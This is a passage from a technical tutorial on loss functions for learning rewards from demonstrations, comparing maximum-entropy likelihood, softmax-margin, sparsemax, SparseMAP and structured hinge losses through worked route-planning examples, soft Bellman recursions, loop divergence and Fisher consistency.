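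For every such loss with a strictly convex Ω, the gradient is the expected feature counts under the best p minus the demonstrated ones, so feature matching at an unregularized optimum does not depend on Shannon's entropy. Temperature can also be traded for the scale of the scores in all of these losses, because multiplying Ω by t gives the same loss as dividing the scores by t and multiplying the resulting loss by t.

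Setting Ω to zero gives the perceptron loss. Blondel and colleagues obtain the structured hinge loss by subtracting the expected task cost from Ω, which makes the regularizer depend on the demonstration. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) points out that the regularizers for the likelihood and perceptron losses do not depend on the demonstration.

The quadratic regularizer that Pillutla and colleagues used for smoothing, Ω(p) = ½ Σ p(y')², gives the sparsemax loss. For two options and a lead of z, this loss is (1 − z)²/4 when z is between −1 and 1, zero when z is above 1, and −z when z is below −1. The table compares it with losses from the temperature family.

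| Lead z | Negative log-likelihood | Sparsemax | Perceptron | Hinge, task cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sparsemax loss is smooth, like the log-likelihood loss, but reaches exactly zero once the lead is 1, like the hinge loss, and does so without a task cost. For the three routes, sparsemax gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

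### Where the margin comes from

Blondel and colleagues show that the zero probabilities and the margin have the same cause. Suppose the entropy has the form Σ h(p(y')) and the demonstrated route has all the probability. Moving a small amount δ to an alternative lowers the expected score by zδ, where z is the demonstrated route's lead in score over that alternative. It also raises the entropy by about (h'(0) − h'(1))δ, where h' is the slope of h. The move therefore doesn't increase the sum of expected score and entropy if z is at least h'(0) − h'(1). This difference is the margin, the lead over every alternative at which the loss becomes zero.

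Shannon's entropy has an infinite slope at zero, so even a very unlikely route is worth a little probability, and no finite lead brings the loss to zero. Another family, the Tsallis entropies, has a parameter α:

H_α(p) = (1 − Σ p(y')^α)/(α(α − 1)).

The entropy becomes Shannon's as α approaches 1, and it gives sparsemax at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, the entropy vanishes, leaving the perceptron loss. The margin is 1/(α − 1), which is 2 at α = 1.5, 1 at α = 2 and 0.5 at α = 3.

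Raising α therefore gives a second path between the two families, besides changing the temperature. As α rises from 1 to infinity with the temperature fixed at 1, the softmax-margin loss passes through a cost-augmented sparsemax loss and ends at the structured hinge loss. For every α above 1, the loss reaches zero at a finite lead, whereas on the temperature path this happens only in the limit.

The two paths also approach the hinge loss at different rates. H_α is at most 1/(α(α − 1)) for any number of trajectories, and this also bounds the distance to the hinge loss. The bound is below 0.1 at α = 3.71. On the temperature path, guaranteeing a distance below 0.1 for the 20 by 20 grid requires a temperature of about 0.004.

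For classification, Bondugula and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case expected error over all distributions that match the features within the tolerances. They vary the measure of error from the logarithmic loss, which gives back the likelihood, to the probability of choosing the wrong class. With two classes, the latter gives the loss max(0, (1 − z)/2, −z), which is zero when the lead z is at least 1, like the hinge loss, but has an extra corner at z = −1. The problem is convex for every measure in this range.

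### Probabilities without a likelihood

Minimizing the loss generally amounts to maximizing the probability of the demonstrations only with Shannon's entropy. A sparsemax model may give the demonstrated route a probability of zero, which would make the negative log-likelihood infinite. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026), which applies these losses to economists' models of choice, shows that the Fenchel-Young loss stays finite in such cases. The loss can then differ between two sets of utilities that give the same probabilities.

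Sparsemax can nevertheless recover the demonstrator's probabilities. For two options, it gives the first a probability of (1 + z)/2 when the first option's lead z is between −1 and 1. For the driver who takes A three days out of four, the best lead is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.75. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, explain why the ordinary hinge loss can't do this. Its best lead is 1 for any majority, whether the driver takes A on 51 percent of days or 99 percent, so the lead doesn't determine the probability. Sparsemax also has a margin, so having a margin doesn't by itself prevent a loss from recovering probabilities.

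### SparseMAP for routes

Sparsemax is hard to use for trajectories because computing it exactly can require the scores of exponentially many routes. A related loss, SparseMAP, applies the quadratic regularizer to the average use of each road segment instead. If a route is a vector y with a 1 for each segment it uses and a 0 for every other segment, and θ is the vector of segment rewards, then the route's score is θ·y. SparseMAP finds the mixture of routes whose average vector μ is closest to θ.

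Computing the SparseMAP solution takes only repeated calls to an ordinary planner. Each call adds a route to the mixture or adjusts the mixture's proportions, and the final mixture needs at most about as many routes as there are segments. The average vector is unique, but several mixtures of routes may produce it, so SparseMAP may not determine the probability of a particular route.

Its margin has a direct interpretation for routes. The loss is zero when the demonstrated route y is itself the closest point to θ, which happens when (θ − y)·(y' − y) ≤ 0 for every other route y'. Rearranging gives

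θ·y − θ·y' ≥ y·y − y·y'.

The right side is the number of segments on the demonstrated route that are not on the alternative. If the two routes have the same number of segments, it is also the number of segments on the alternative that the demonstrator did not use, which is the task cost in the three-route town. For such routes, SparseMAP requires the same margins as maximum margin planning without an added task cost. Blondel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for outputs whose vectors have equal norm. The designer has less control than with an explicit task cost, because the margin depends on how the vectors represent the routes.

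### Recent uses in inverse optimization

Learning a reward from demonstrations is closely related to inverse optimization, which infers an objective that makes observed decisions optimal or nearly so. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys the field and includes inverse reinforcement learning as the approach for large sequential problems. When no objective makes all the decisions optimal, the methods it reviews minimize a measure of how far the decisions are from optimal. One such measure, the perceptron loss, is the best achievable score minus the score of the observed decision.

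*Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) uses Fenchel-Young losses to measure how well a predicted objective fits an observed decision. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) analyses the conditional random field and SparseMAP losses together, because strongly convex regularizers make both smooth. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) applies a Fenchel-Young loss to scheduling repairs on a power network, where decisions can be discrete, continuous or mixed.

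*Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems* (2025) smooths the maximum with random noise instead of an explicit entropy. It adds noise to the costs, finds the cheapest route and averages over many draws. The training update compares the demonstrated route with this average. Adding independent Gumbel noise to the score of each complete route instead would make the average maximum equal to the ordinary soft maximum plus a constant. Economists interpret this noise as unseen shocks to a driver's preferences. Noise on individual segments affects all the routes that share them, so it generally produces a different soft maximum.

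Like SparseMAP, the noise method requires only a program that finds the best output, so it is useful when the exact soft maximum is too hard to compute. For example, a dispatcher can find the best assignment of n drivers to n passengers in about n³ steps. But the likelihood gradient requires averaging over all assignments, which is #P-complete, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. Blondel and colleagues note that projecting onto the set of mixtures of assignments, as SparseMAP does, remains practical.

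## Soft and hard planning over trajectories

Both methods use a planner to compare the demonstrated trajectory with its alternatives. The planner works backwards from the destination and gives each state s a value V(s), which summarizes the scores of all the ways of continuing from there. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s under the current weights, ℓ(s, a) the task cost of that step, and s' the next state. With V = 0 at the destination, the soft Bellman equations are

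Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + κ ℓ(s, a) + V(s')

V(s) = ε log Σ over a of exp(Q(s, a)/ε).

As the temperature ε goes to zero, the second line becomes V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), which is the ordinary Bellman equation. The first line stays the same, so temperature changes only how the planner combines the actions available in each state.

The recursion gives the exact soft maximum over complete trajectories. The exponential of a trajectory's total is a product with one factor per step, so trajectories that begin with the same action share that action's factor. Factoring it out of their sum leaves exp(V(s')/ε). The loss L(ε, κ; w) is therefore V at the starting point minus the demonstrated trajectory's score, w·φ(y).

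In the three-route town, suppose routes A and B share a first segment with a reward of 1, then split at a junction. A's second segment has a reward of 1, and B's has a reward of 0.5. Route C has two separate segments, each with a reward of 0. The scores are 2, 1.5 and 0. If each segment off A has a task cost of 1, the task costs are 0, 1 and 2, as before. With ε = 1 and κ = 1, the value at the junction is log(e^1 + e^1.5) = 1.974, and the value at the start is log(e^2.974 + e^2) = 3.294. Subtracting A's score of 2 gives a softmax-margin loss of 1.294. The hard recursion gives 1.5 at the junction and 2.5 at the start, so the hinge loss is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

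A soft value also depends on the number of good routes. A junction with two equally good routes onward has a value ε log 2 higher than it would with only one. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated why this matters in 2008 with three equally good paths, two of which share their first road. The soft recursion gives each path a probability of one third. A model that chooses softly between actions but values each action by the single best path after it gives the separate path a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each.

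### One training step of each method

With the hinge loss, each training iteration finds one path and then corrects the weights. Ratliff and colleagues subtract the task cost from the current travel cost of each step on a map, which lowers the cost of steps off the demonstrated path, and run an ordinary planner on the altered map. They then adjust the weights to raise the cost of features along the planned path and lower the cost of those along the demonstrated path. If several paths tie for the lowest altered cost, the planner can return any of them.

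The likelihood requires an average over all paths, which takes two passes to compute. The backward pass computes the soft values with κ = 0, which give each action a probability of exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/ε). The forward pass places a probability of 1 on the starting point and spreads it along the roads according to these action probabilities. The total probability that passes through each segment is its expected number of visits. Softmax-margin training uses the same two passes, with the task costs added to the rewards.

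The table gives the visit counts for the town at ε = 1, or in the limit for the hinge loss.

| Segment | Demonstrated | Likelihood | Softmax-margin | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by A and B | 1 | 0.922 | 0.726 | 1 |
| Second segment of A | 1 | 0.574 | 0.274 | 0 |
| Second segment of B | 0 | 0.348 | 0.452 | 1 |
| Each segment of C | 0 | 0.078 | 0.274 | 0 |

Each update compares the feature counts from these visits with the demonstrated counts. The shared segment and route C contribute nothing to the hinge update. The other two updates raise the reward of the shared segment's features and lower the reward of route C's.

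### What the soft passes cost

A shortest-path program is fast because, once it has found the shortest route to a junction, it can ignore every other route there. A* search saves more work by using an optimistic estimate of the remaining distance to choose where to search next. Monfort, Lake and colleagues point out in *Softstar* that a soft planner cannot ignore a path just because it is suboptimal, since every path contributes to the sum it computes.

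Their algorithm adapts A*. It explores the states that could contribute most, keeps a bound on the combined weight of all the paths it has not explored, and stops when that bound is small enough. They used it to predict how people draw letters, where a letter with 16 nodes and 15 edges has about 9.47 million states. Distance estimates made for ordinary A* may be too high for this algorithm. The soft distance to the goal is never longer than the shortest path and is usually shorter, so an estimate can be below the length of the shortest path but still above the soft distance.

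The usual alternative is to sweep over the whole graph repeatedly. The original backward pass starts with information only at the destination, and each sweep spreads it one segment further. Handling arbitrary destinations therefore takes at least as many sweeps as the diameter of the graph. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues start instead from the hard values, which a shortest-path search computes quickly. These are never above the soft values and are closer to them than the original starting values are. The change made training 16 percent faster without reducing accuracy. It should help more at lower temperatures, where the two sets of values are closer.

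Both passes also have a closed form. If the matrix M contains exp(r/ε) for each road from one state to another, then M + M² + M³ + … adds up the contributions of paths of every length. If the series converges, it equals M(I − M)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Monfort and colleagues consider the matrix inversion too computationally demanding for typical applications. Barnes and colleagues solved the forward pass directly on artificial street grids. This was faster up to about 10,000 nodes but gave no further benefit on larger grids.

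A standard eigenvector program was also tried for the backward pass. It computes exp(V/ε), which shrinks exponentially with distance from the destination. The program was accurate for a handful of nearby nodes, but further away it often returned negative numbers, which have no logarithm. Working with logarithms throughout avoids this problem. Lowering the temperature ε makes exp(V/ε) shrink faster, so using logarithms matters even more near the hinge limit.

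### The gap grows with the length of the trip

The soft maximum exceeds the maximum by at most ε log N, where N is the number of trajectories. If a trajectory has at most T steps, and each state offers at most |A| actions, the excess is at most

ε T log |A|.

In the recursion, each backward step replaces a maximum over at most |A| numbers with a soft maximum, which adds at most ε log |A|, so T steps add at most εT log |A|. On the grid of 20 by 20 blocks, a shortest route has 40 steps with at most two choices each, so the bound is 27.7ε. Using the exact value of log N gives 25.6ε, so the bound from counting steps and actions is only slightly looser here.

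The driving trips in the Google Maps data average 99.5 road segments. If every segment has three possible next segments, the bound for a trip of that length is about 109ε, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 points requires a temperature of about 0.0009. A higher temperature may still be acceptable, because the task cost also grows with trip length. If each segment off the demonstrated route adds 1 to the task cost, a completely wrong route of T segments has a task cost of T. At ε = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.11T, or 11 percent of that task cost.

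Discounting the next state's value by a factor γ < 1 at each step also limits the gap, because the errors then form a geometric series. The gap is at most ε log |A|/(1 − γ), however long the trajectory is. With γ = 0.99 and three actions, this bound is about 110ε, nearly the same as for the average Google Maps trip.

### Loops can make the soft value infinite

A driver can go round the block any number of times before reaching the destination, so a road network with loops has infinitely many trajectories. A hard planner can still find the best trajectory as long as every loop loses reward, but the sum in the log-partition function may diverge even then.

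Consider a state with an exit to the destination that has a reward of 0, and two self-loops, actions that lead straight back to the same state, each with a reward of −c. The best plan is to leave at once, so the maximum is 0. There are 2ⁿ trajectories that go round n times, each with a score of −nc. The partition function is therefore

Σ over n ≥ 0 of 2ⁿ exp(−nc/ε) = 1/(1 − 2 exp(−c/ε)),

provided that 2 exp(−c/ε) is below 1, which means that c/ε must exceed log 2, or about 0.693. Otherwise the number of trajectories grows at least as fast as their weights shrink, and the sum is infinite. With c = 0.5, the sum diverges at ε = 1 and converges at ε = 0.5. The threshold is a temperature of 0.721.

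| Temperature ε | c/ε | 2 exp(−c/ε) | Soft value | Expected number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.213 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.979 | 2.71 | 46.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.736 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Limit | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So for these rewards, a path runs from the hard maximum up to a temperature of 0.721, but it doesn't reach the ordinary likelihood at ε = 1.

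Monfort and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which all occur in this example. If the loops had a positive reward, the most likely plan would be infinitely long. If c is positive but c/ε is below log 2, the most likely plan is to leave at once, but the expected length is infinite. The expected length is finite only when c/ε is above log 2.

When the sum diverges, cutting it off at a fixed horizon gives a finite soft value that depends mainly on the cutoff. At ε = 1, allowing at most 100 loops gives a soft value of 21.1, and allowing 1,000 gives 194.9. In their Pittsburgh experiments, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which saved time and limited the number of cycles.

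### The eigenvalue condition

For a general road network, let B be the matrix with an entry exp(r/ε) for each road between two states other than the destination, and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of Bⁿ is the total weight of all n-step paths from one of these states to another. The dominant eigenvalue of B is the factor by which the total weight eventually grows or shrinks with each extra step, and it determines whether the sum over n converges. Barnes and colleagues prove that the likelihood loss is finite if this eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. They credit Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) with briefly noting the condition earlier. In the two-loop example, B has a single entry, 2 exp(−c/ε), so the condition is the same as before.

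Checking the row sums of B is often enough to show that the loss is finite, because the dominant eigenvalue is never larger than the largest row sum. If each state has at most d possible next steps and every step has a cost above ε log d, each row sums to less than 1 and the loss is finite. For d = 3, a cost of 1.1ε per step is enough.

The eigenvalue also determines how quickly the backward pass converges. When the loss is finite, each sweep eventually multiplies the error by the eigenvalue. In the example, halving the error takes two or three sweeps at ε = 0.5 and about 33 at ε = 0.7.

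The eigenvalue changes as the weights change during training. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them with careful initialization, learning rates and stopping conditions. Training can't start from all-zero weights, a common starting point elsewhere, because every road in B then has a weight of 1 and the sum diverges on any ordinary road network. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that if the demonstrated trips all end after finitely many steps, the weights that solve the maximum entropy problem must give a convergent sum. For linear rewards, Barnes and colleagues also show that the weights with a finite loss form a convex set, so the loss stays finite along the straight line from a valid starting point to the solution.

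The task cost makes divergence more likely, because it raises the reward of every step off the demonstrated route. If a loop with c = 0.5 has a task cost of 0.3, the cost-augmented reward is −0.2 and the threshold temperature falls from 0.721 to 0.289. If the task cost is 1, the cost-augmented reward is +0.5 and even the hard maximum is infinite. The hinge loss on a network with loops therefore needs travel costs that outweigh the task costs around every loop. Standard shortest-path programs are stricter and don't accept a negative cost on any segment. Barnes and colleagues gave maximum margin planning a fixed bias 0.001 larger than the margin, presumably to keep every segment's cost positive after the margin is subtracted.

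When the cost-augmented sum converges at some temperature ε₀, the hinge limit holds even with infinitely many trajectories. Let M be the largest cost-augmented score, and let K be the sum of exp((score − M)/ε₀) over all trajectories. No score exceeds M, so lowering the temperature never increases any term of this sum. For every ε up to ε₀, the soft maximum exceeds M by at most ε log K, with the finite number K in place of N. In the example without a task cost, taking ε₀ = 0.5 gives K = 3.8, and the gap at ε = 0.1 is at most 0.13.

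### Random outcomes and luck

So far each action has led to one known next state. When the next state is random, the planner has to summarize the possible outcomes as well as the possible actions, and there are two ways of doing so. The model of whole trajectories from 2008 multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated score by the probability of its random outcomes. Its recursion at temperature ε is

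Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ε log E[exp(V(s')/ε)],

where the expectation E is over the next state. (A task cost adds κ ℓ(s, a), as before.) The alternative is to average the values themselves:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')].

By Jensen's inequality, the first version is never lower than the second for the same next values. The difference rewards actions that might turn out well by luck. Suppose a driver can take a ring road with a reward of −4, or a bridge that is open half the time. The bridge's reward is 0 if it is open and −10 if it is closed, and the driver finds out only on arrival. Its expected reward is −5, so the ring road is better.

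| Temperature ε | Bridge's value, whole trajectories | Probability of choosing it | Bridge's value, average | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | 0.965 | −5 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.999 | −5 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | −0.07 | 1.000 | −5 | 0.00005 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |

The whole-trajectory model strongly favours the bridge, and lowering the temperature makes this worse. In the limit, its planner assumes that every random event turns out as well as possible:

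V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + max over possible s' of V(s')].

One could also add the logarithm of the outcome's probability to the score before dividing by the temperature. The bridge's value then tends to −log 2, or about −0.69, instead of 0. The planner still chooses the bridge despite this small penalty for assuming good luck.

The model also changes the odds of the outcomes. At ε = 1, the bridge is open in more than 99.99 percent of the model's trajectories that use it, although the true figure is 50 percent. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) derives the model without the original paper's approximation. It shows that, among the distributions that match the demonstrator's features, the model is the closest to the world's dynamics in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The closest distribution can still depart from the true odds, which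 a driver has no way to change.

Snoswell and colleagues also show that the published algorithms only approximate the model's expected visits. For instance, the original forward pass uses the true probability of each outcome, but the model's visit counts depend on the altered probabilities. Their exact algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the longest demonstration, and it improved reward learning in their experiments. However, the exact gradient still optimizes a model that overstates the probability of lucky outcomes.

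### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, correct the model by maximizing causal entropy instead of the entropy of the complete trajectory. Gleave and Toyer split the trajectory entropy into two parts, the randomness of the state transitions and the randomness of the agent's choices. Maximizing the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes, because these add entropy even if the agent's choice is certain. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the agent's choices. It sums the uncertainty about each action given only what the agent knows when choosing it, so a driver's decision to take the bridge cannot depend on whether the bridge later turns out to be open.

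Maximizing causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's expected features gives the recursion that averages V(s'). The algorithm still has a backward and a forward pass, and the forward pass uses the true transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, among policies that receive the states one at a time, the resulting policy has the smallest worst-case prediction loss over all demonstrators with the same expected features. Maximizing ordinary conditional entropy and then averaging over future states does not have this guarantee. The two entropies are equal when transitions are deterministic.

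The causal version has the right hard limit for maximum margin planning. Replacing its soft maximum with a maximum gives ordinary value iteration, the standard algorithm for maximizing expected reward in a random environment:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + κ ℓ(s, a) + E[V(s')]].

In lecture slides on robot learning, Songhwai Oh writes the constraints of maximum margin planning with the task cost added to the reward and the next state's value averaged over possible outcomes. Lowering the temperature of the whole-trajectory model instead produces a planner that acts as if random outcomes will be favorable, and adding the task cost does not correct this.

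The match with the hinge loss also depends on how one represents the demonstration. Ratliff and colleagues use the demonstrated policy's expected visits to each state and action, whereas a single observed trip reflects luck as well as choices. For one trip at ε = 1, the causal negative log-likelihood equals the starting value V minus the trip's score, plus the difference between V(s') and its expected value at each step. These differences average to zero over many trips but need not sum to zero on a single trip. Without them, a demonstrator who took the bridge and found it open would get a lower loss than one who made the same choice and found it closed.

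The temperature has no effect on the average action when rewards are quadratic and the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. For this case, Ziebart and colleagues give a closed form for the soft values, whose quadratic part follows the same recursion as in hard planning. At every positive temperature, the soft policy is a normal distribution centred on the optimal action, and the temperature changes only its spread.

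## What each objective learns from an inconsistent demonstrator

Real drivers take different routes on different days, so no reward can make every observed trip score above all its alternatives. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues gave this as a reason to avoid margin methods, writing that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than any alternative. They expected this to happen often, because demonstrators make mistakes and a planner may capture only part of the world that the demonstrator responds to.

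They did not say what the drawbacks are. If the worry is that the training problem has no solution, slack variables fix that, because any weights satisfy the margin constraints when there is enough slack. In *Robot Learning*, Oh writes the program with a separate multiplier on each demonstration's slack, so a designer could give less weight to trips that look like mistakes.

Slack ensures that training returns some weights, but they may not describe the driver. To find out whether they do, suppose there are unlimited demonstrations, no regularization, and scores that can take any values. Training then minimizes the expected loss, which is the average loss over routes, weighted by how often the driver takes each one. The scores that minimize it are called the population minimizer, and any error in them comes from the loss itself.

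### Three routes and no majority

Suppose a driver takes route A on 40 percent of days, B on 30 percent and C on 30 percent, and the task loss is 1 for any route other than the one the driver took that day. Because B and C are interchangeable and the training objectives are convex, some optimal solution gives B and C the same score. We set that score to 0 and call A's score g.

For the likelihood, the expected loss is log(e^g + 2) − 0.4g. Its slope is zero when e^g/(e^g + 2) = 0.4, which gives e^g = 4/3 and

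g = log(4/3) = 0.288.

With this lead, the model's probabilities are exactly 40, 30 and 30 percent.

For the hinge loss, take g between 0 and 1. On days when the driver takes A, the highest cost-augmented score is 1, so the loss is 1 − g. On the other days, A has the highest cost-augmented score, g + 1, so the loss is 1 + g. The expected loss is

0.4(1 − g) + 0.6(1 + g) = 1 + 0.2g.

For negative g it is 1 + 0.4|g|. The minimum is therefore at g = 0, where all three routes have the same score, so a planner could return any of them. If it returns B, it is wrong on 70 percent of days, compared with 60 percent for A.

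Raising A's score reduces the hinge loss on days when the driver takes A and increases it by the same amount on all other days, because A is then the highest-scoring alternative to the driver's choice. So raising A's score lowers the total loss only if the driver takes A more than half the time, not just more often than any other option.

For the softmax-margin loss at temperature ε, write x = exp(g/ε) and c = exp(1/ε). Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

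0.4 × 2c/(x + 2c) = 0.6 × cx/(cx + c + 1),

which simplifies to 3x² + 2cx − 4(c + 1) = 0. At ε = 1, x is 1.498 and A's lead is 0.404. At ε = 0.5, x is 1.691 and the lead is 0.5 × log 1.691 = 0.263. As ε goes to zero, c grows without limit and x tends to 2. The lead is then about ε log 2, which vanishes in the limit.

Softmax-margin therefore puts A first at every positive temperature. It puts the most common route first for any frequencies, as long as every mistake carries the same penalty. If two routes had equal scores but different frequencies, slightly raising the score of the more common one and lowering the other by the same amount would reduce the expected loss. But the size of A's lead is wrong. Dividing the scores by the training temperature and converting them to probabilities gives A 42.8 percent at ε = 1 and 45.8 percent at ε = 0.5, and the figure approaches 50 percent as ε approaches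 0.

*Multicategory large margin classification methods* constructs smooth versions of three multi-class hinge losses, each with a temperature parameter. As the temperature goes to zero, the population minimizers of the smooth losses also converge to those of the hinge losses.

### One route with a majority

If the driver takes A on 60 percent of days and B and C on 20 percent each, the expected hinge loss for g between 0 and 1 is

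0.6(1 − g) + 0.4(1 + g) = 1 − 0.2g.

The average hinge loss falls until g = 1, then rises, because the loss on A's days is now zero while the loss on other days keeps growing. The best lead is therefore 1. If A's share is p, the slope below g = 1 is 1 − 2p, which is negative whenever A has a majority, so the best lead is the same for any majority short of 100 percent, as it is with two routes. Maximum likelihood gives a lead of log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or 1.099, which grows with the majority. For softmax-margin, the equation becomes x² − cx − 3(c + 1) = 0.

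| Loss | A's lead at 40/30/30 | A's probability | A's lead at 60/20/20 | A's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.288 | 0.400 | 1.099 | 0.600 |
| Softmax-margin, ε = 1 | 0.404 | 0.428 | 1.602 | 0.713 |
| Softmax-margin, ε = 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.458 | 1.148 | 0.832 |
| Softmax-margin, ε = 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Structured hinge | 0 | – | 1 | – |

The hinge loss also does not preserve the order of the less common routes. If the shares of routes A, B and C are 60, 30 and 10 percent, the best hinge scores are still 1, 0 and 0, whereas maximizing the likelihood scores B higher than C by log 3. This matters when A is closed, because the hinge scores for B and C are tied.

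Squaring the hinge loss, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their 2006 experiments, helps only when the demonstrator chooses one route more than half the time. With a 60/20/20 split, the expected loss is 0.6(1 − g)² + 0.4(1 + g)², where g is the majority route's lead in score, and it is smallest at g = 0.2. In general, the best lead is 2p − 1, where p is the majority route's share of the choices, so the lead shows how large the majority is. With a 40/30/30 split, the squared loss still gives all three routes the same score.

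### Fisher consistency

A loss is Fisher consistent for a task cost if, whatever the demonstrator's frequencies, every population minimizer leads to a prediction with the lowest possible expected task cost. When every mistake has the same task cost, the best prediction is the most common route. The likelihood is Fisher consistent for this cost, but the 40/30/30 example shows that the hinge loss is not.

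The problem doesn't arise with only two routes, because one of them always has at least half the trips. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) credits *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) with the result that, when there are more than two outputs and all errors are penalized equally, the hinge loss is consistent only if one output has a probability of at least one half.

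Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, explain the failure geometrically. They first prove that low training loss guarantees low error as data accumulate if and only if the loss has a property called classification calibration, essentially Fisher consistency. They then consider three classes with equal scores, where every demonstration has a hinge loss of 1. These scores are optimal whether the demonstrator splits evenly between A and B, B and C, or A and C. Any rule for choosing a route from equal scores is wrong in one of these three cases.

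Smoothing the corner of the hinge doesn't make the loss consistent. Tewari and Bartlett consider losses that apply a convex function to the lead over each rival and take the largest result. They find that none of these losses is consistent, whichever function is used, because the maximum over rivals creates another corner. Softmax-margin avoids the problem because it replaces that maximum.

### Task costs that suit the hinge loss

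Equal costs are unusual in route planning, where a plan that shares most of its road with the driver's route is a smaller mistake than one that shares little. Suppose routes A, B and C lie side by side in that order. Confusing neighbouring routes has a task cost of 1, and confusing A with C has a task cost of 2. The driver's frequencies are again 40, 30 and 30 percent. The expected task cost is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 for A, 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for B and 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 for C. The best plan is therefore B, even though the driver takes A most often.

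Minimizing the hinge loss now gives the right answer, route B. Scores of −1, 0 and −1 give a loss of 2 when the driver takes A or C and 0 when the driver takes B. The average loss is 1.4, which is the minimum. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the hinge loss is consistent whenever the task cost is a distance along a tree, and a line of routes is the simplest case. For these costs, the lowest expected hinge loss is exactly twice the lowest expected task cost.

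The likelihood still puts A ahead by 0.288, so a planner that picks the highest-scoring route picks the wrong one. If the task cost counts planned segments that the driver doesn't use, the planner can correct this by setting each segment's cost to the learned probability that the driver avoids it, then finding the route with the lowest total cost. Softmax-margin puts B ahead by about 0.14 at ε = 1 without this extra step.

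For other costs, Nowak-Vila and colleagues give a strict necessary condition. The cost must be a distance, and for any three outputs, some output (possibly one of the three) must lie on a shortest path between each pair. Three routes with equal costs and no shared roads fail this test if no other route lies between them. If the cost is a distance but fails the test, the hinge loss still gives the right answer whenever one output has at least half the probability.

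On a long trip, a complete route may rarely have a majority. A driver who makes 20 independent choices between two roads and takes the usual one 95 percent of the time drives the whole usual route on only 36 percent of days. If the task cost is 1 for any deviation, the usual route lacks the majority that the hinge loss requires. If the score and the task cost are instead sums over the choices, the maximum splits into 20 separate hinge losses with two options each. The usual road has a majority at each choice, so the hinge loss ranks the usual route first. A junction with three options and no majority would still cause a tie.

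An additive task cost is therefore more than a computational convenience for maximum margin planning. It can also make the learned ranking more reliable.

Other losses work for a wider range of costs. Liu proposes either adding bounds to the training problem or truncating the hinge loss so that it stops growing, although truncation makes it non-convex. One form of the hinge loss maximizes expected score plus expected task cost over distributions of routes. Nowak-Vila and colleagues' Restricted-Max-Margin loss restricts this maximization to distributions for which the demonstrated route would be the best prediction. This restores consistency for equal costs, but it isn't clear that an efficient algorithm exists for large structured problems.

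An older alternative, the Max-Min-Margin loss, replaces the expected cost of predicting the demonstrated route with the expected cost of the best prediction. It is consistent for every task cost. With equal costs, it puts A ahead by exactly 1 for both the 40/30/30 driver and a 60/20/20 driver, so it identifies the best route but still doesn't recover the frequencies.

### Recovering probabilities costs sparsity

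The hinge loss does not preserve the demonstrator's choice frequencies, but its solution can be unaffected by much of the data. In a support vector machine, only the examples called support vectors affect the solution, and having fewer of them makes prediction faster. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) shows that, for two classes, a loss that allows probabilities to be recovered does not have this advantage.

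A corner in the loss keeps the best lead constant over a range of probabilities. Bartlett and Tewari show that if one can instead recover a particular probability, such as 30 percent, from the lead, then in the limit every example with a probability between 30 and 70 percent becomes a support vector.

They also describe losses between the two extremes, such as one third of the squared hinge loss plus two thirds of the ordinary hinge loss. The lead that minimizes this expected loss is 4p − 2 when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, so p can be recovered from the lead. Outside that range, the lead stays at −1 for smaller p and at 1 for larger p, until p reaches 0 or 1.

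| Loss | Probabilities it can recover | Support vectors when one option has 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | none | 20 percent |
| One third squared hinge, two thirds hinge | 25 to 75 percent | 40 percent |
| Squared hinge | all | 100 percent |

The figures in the last column are limits for large samples. The hinge figure is twice the lowest possible error rate, here 10 percent.

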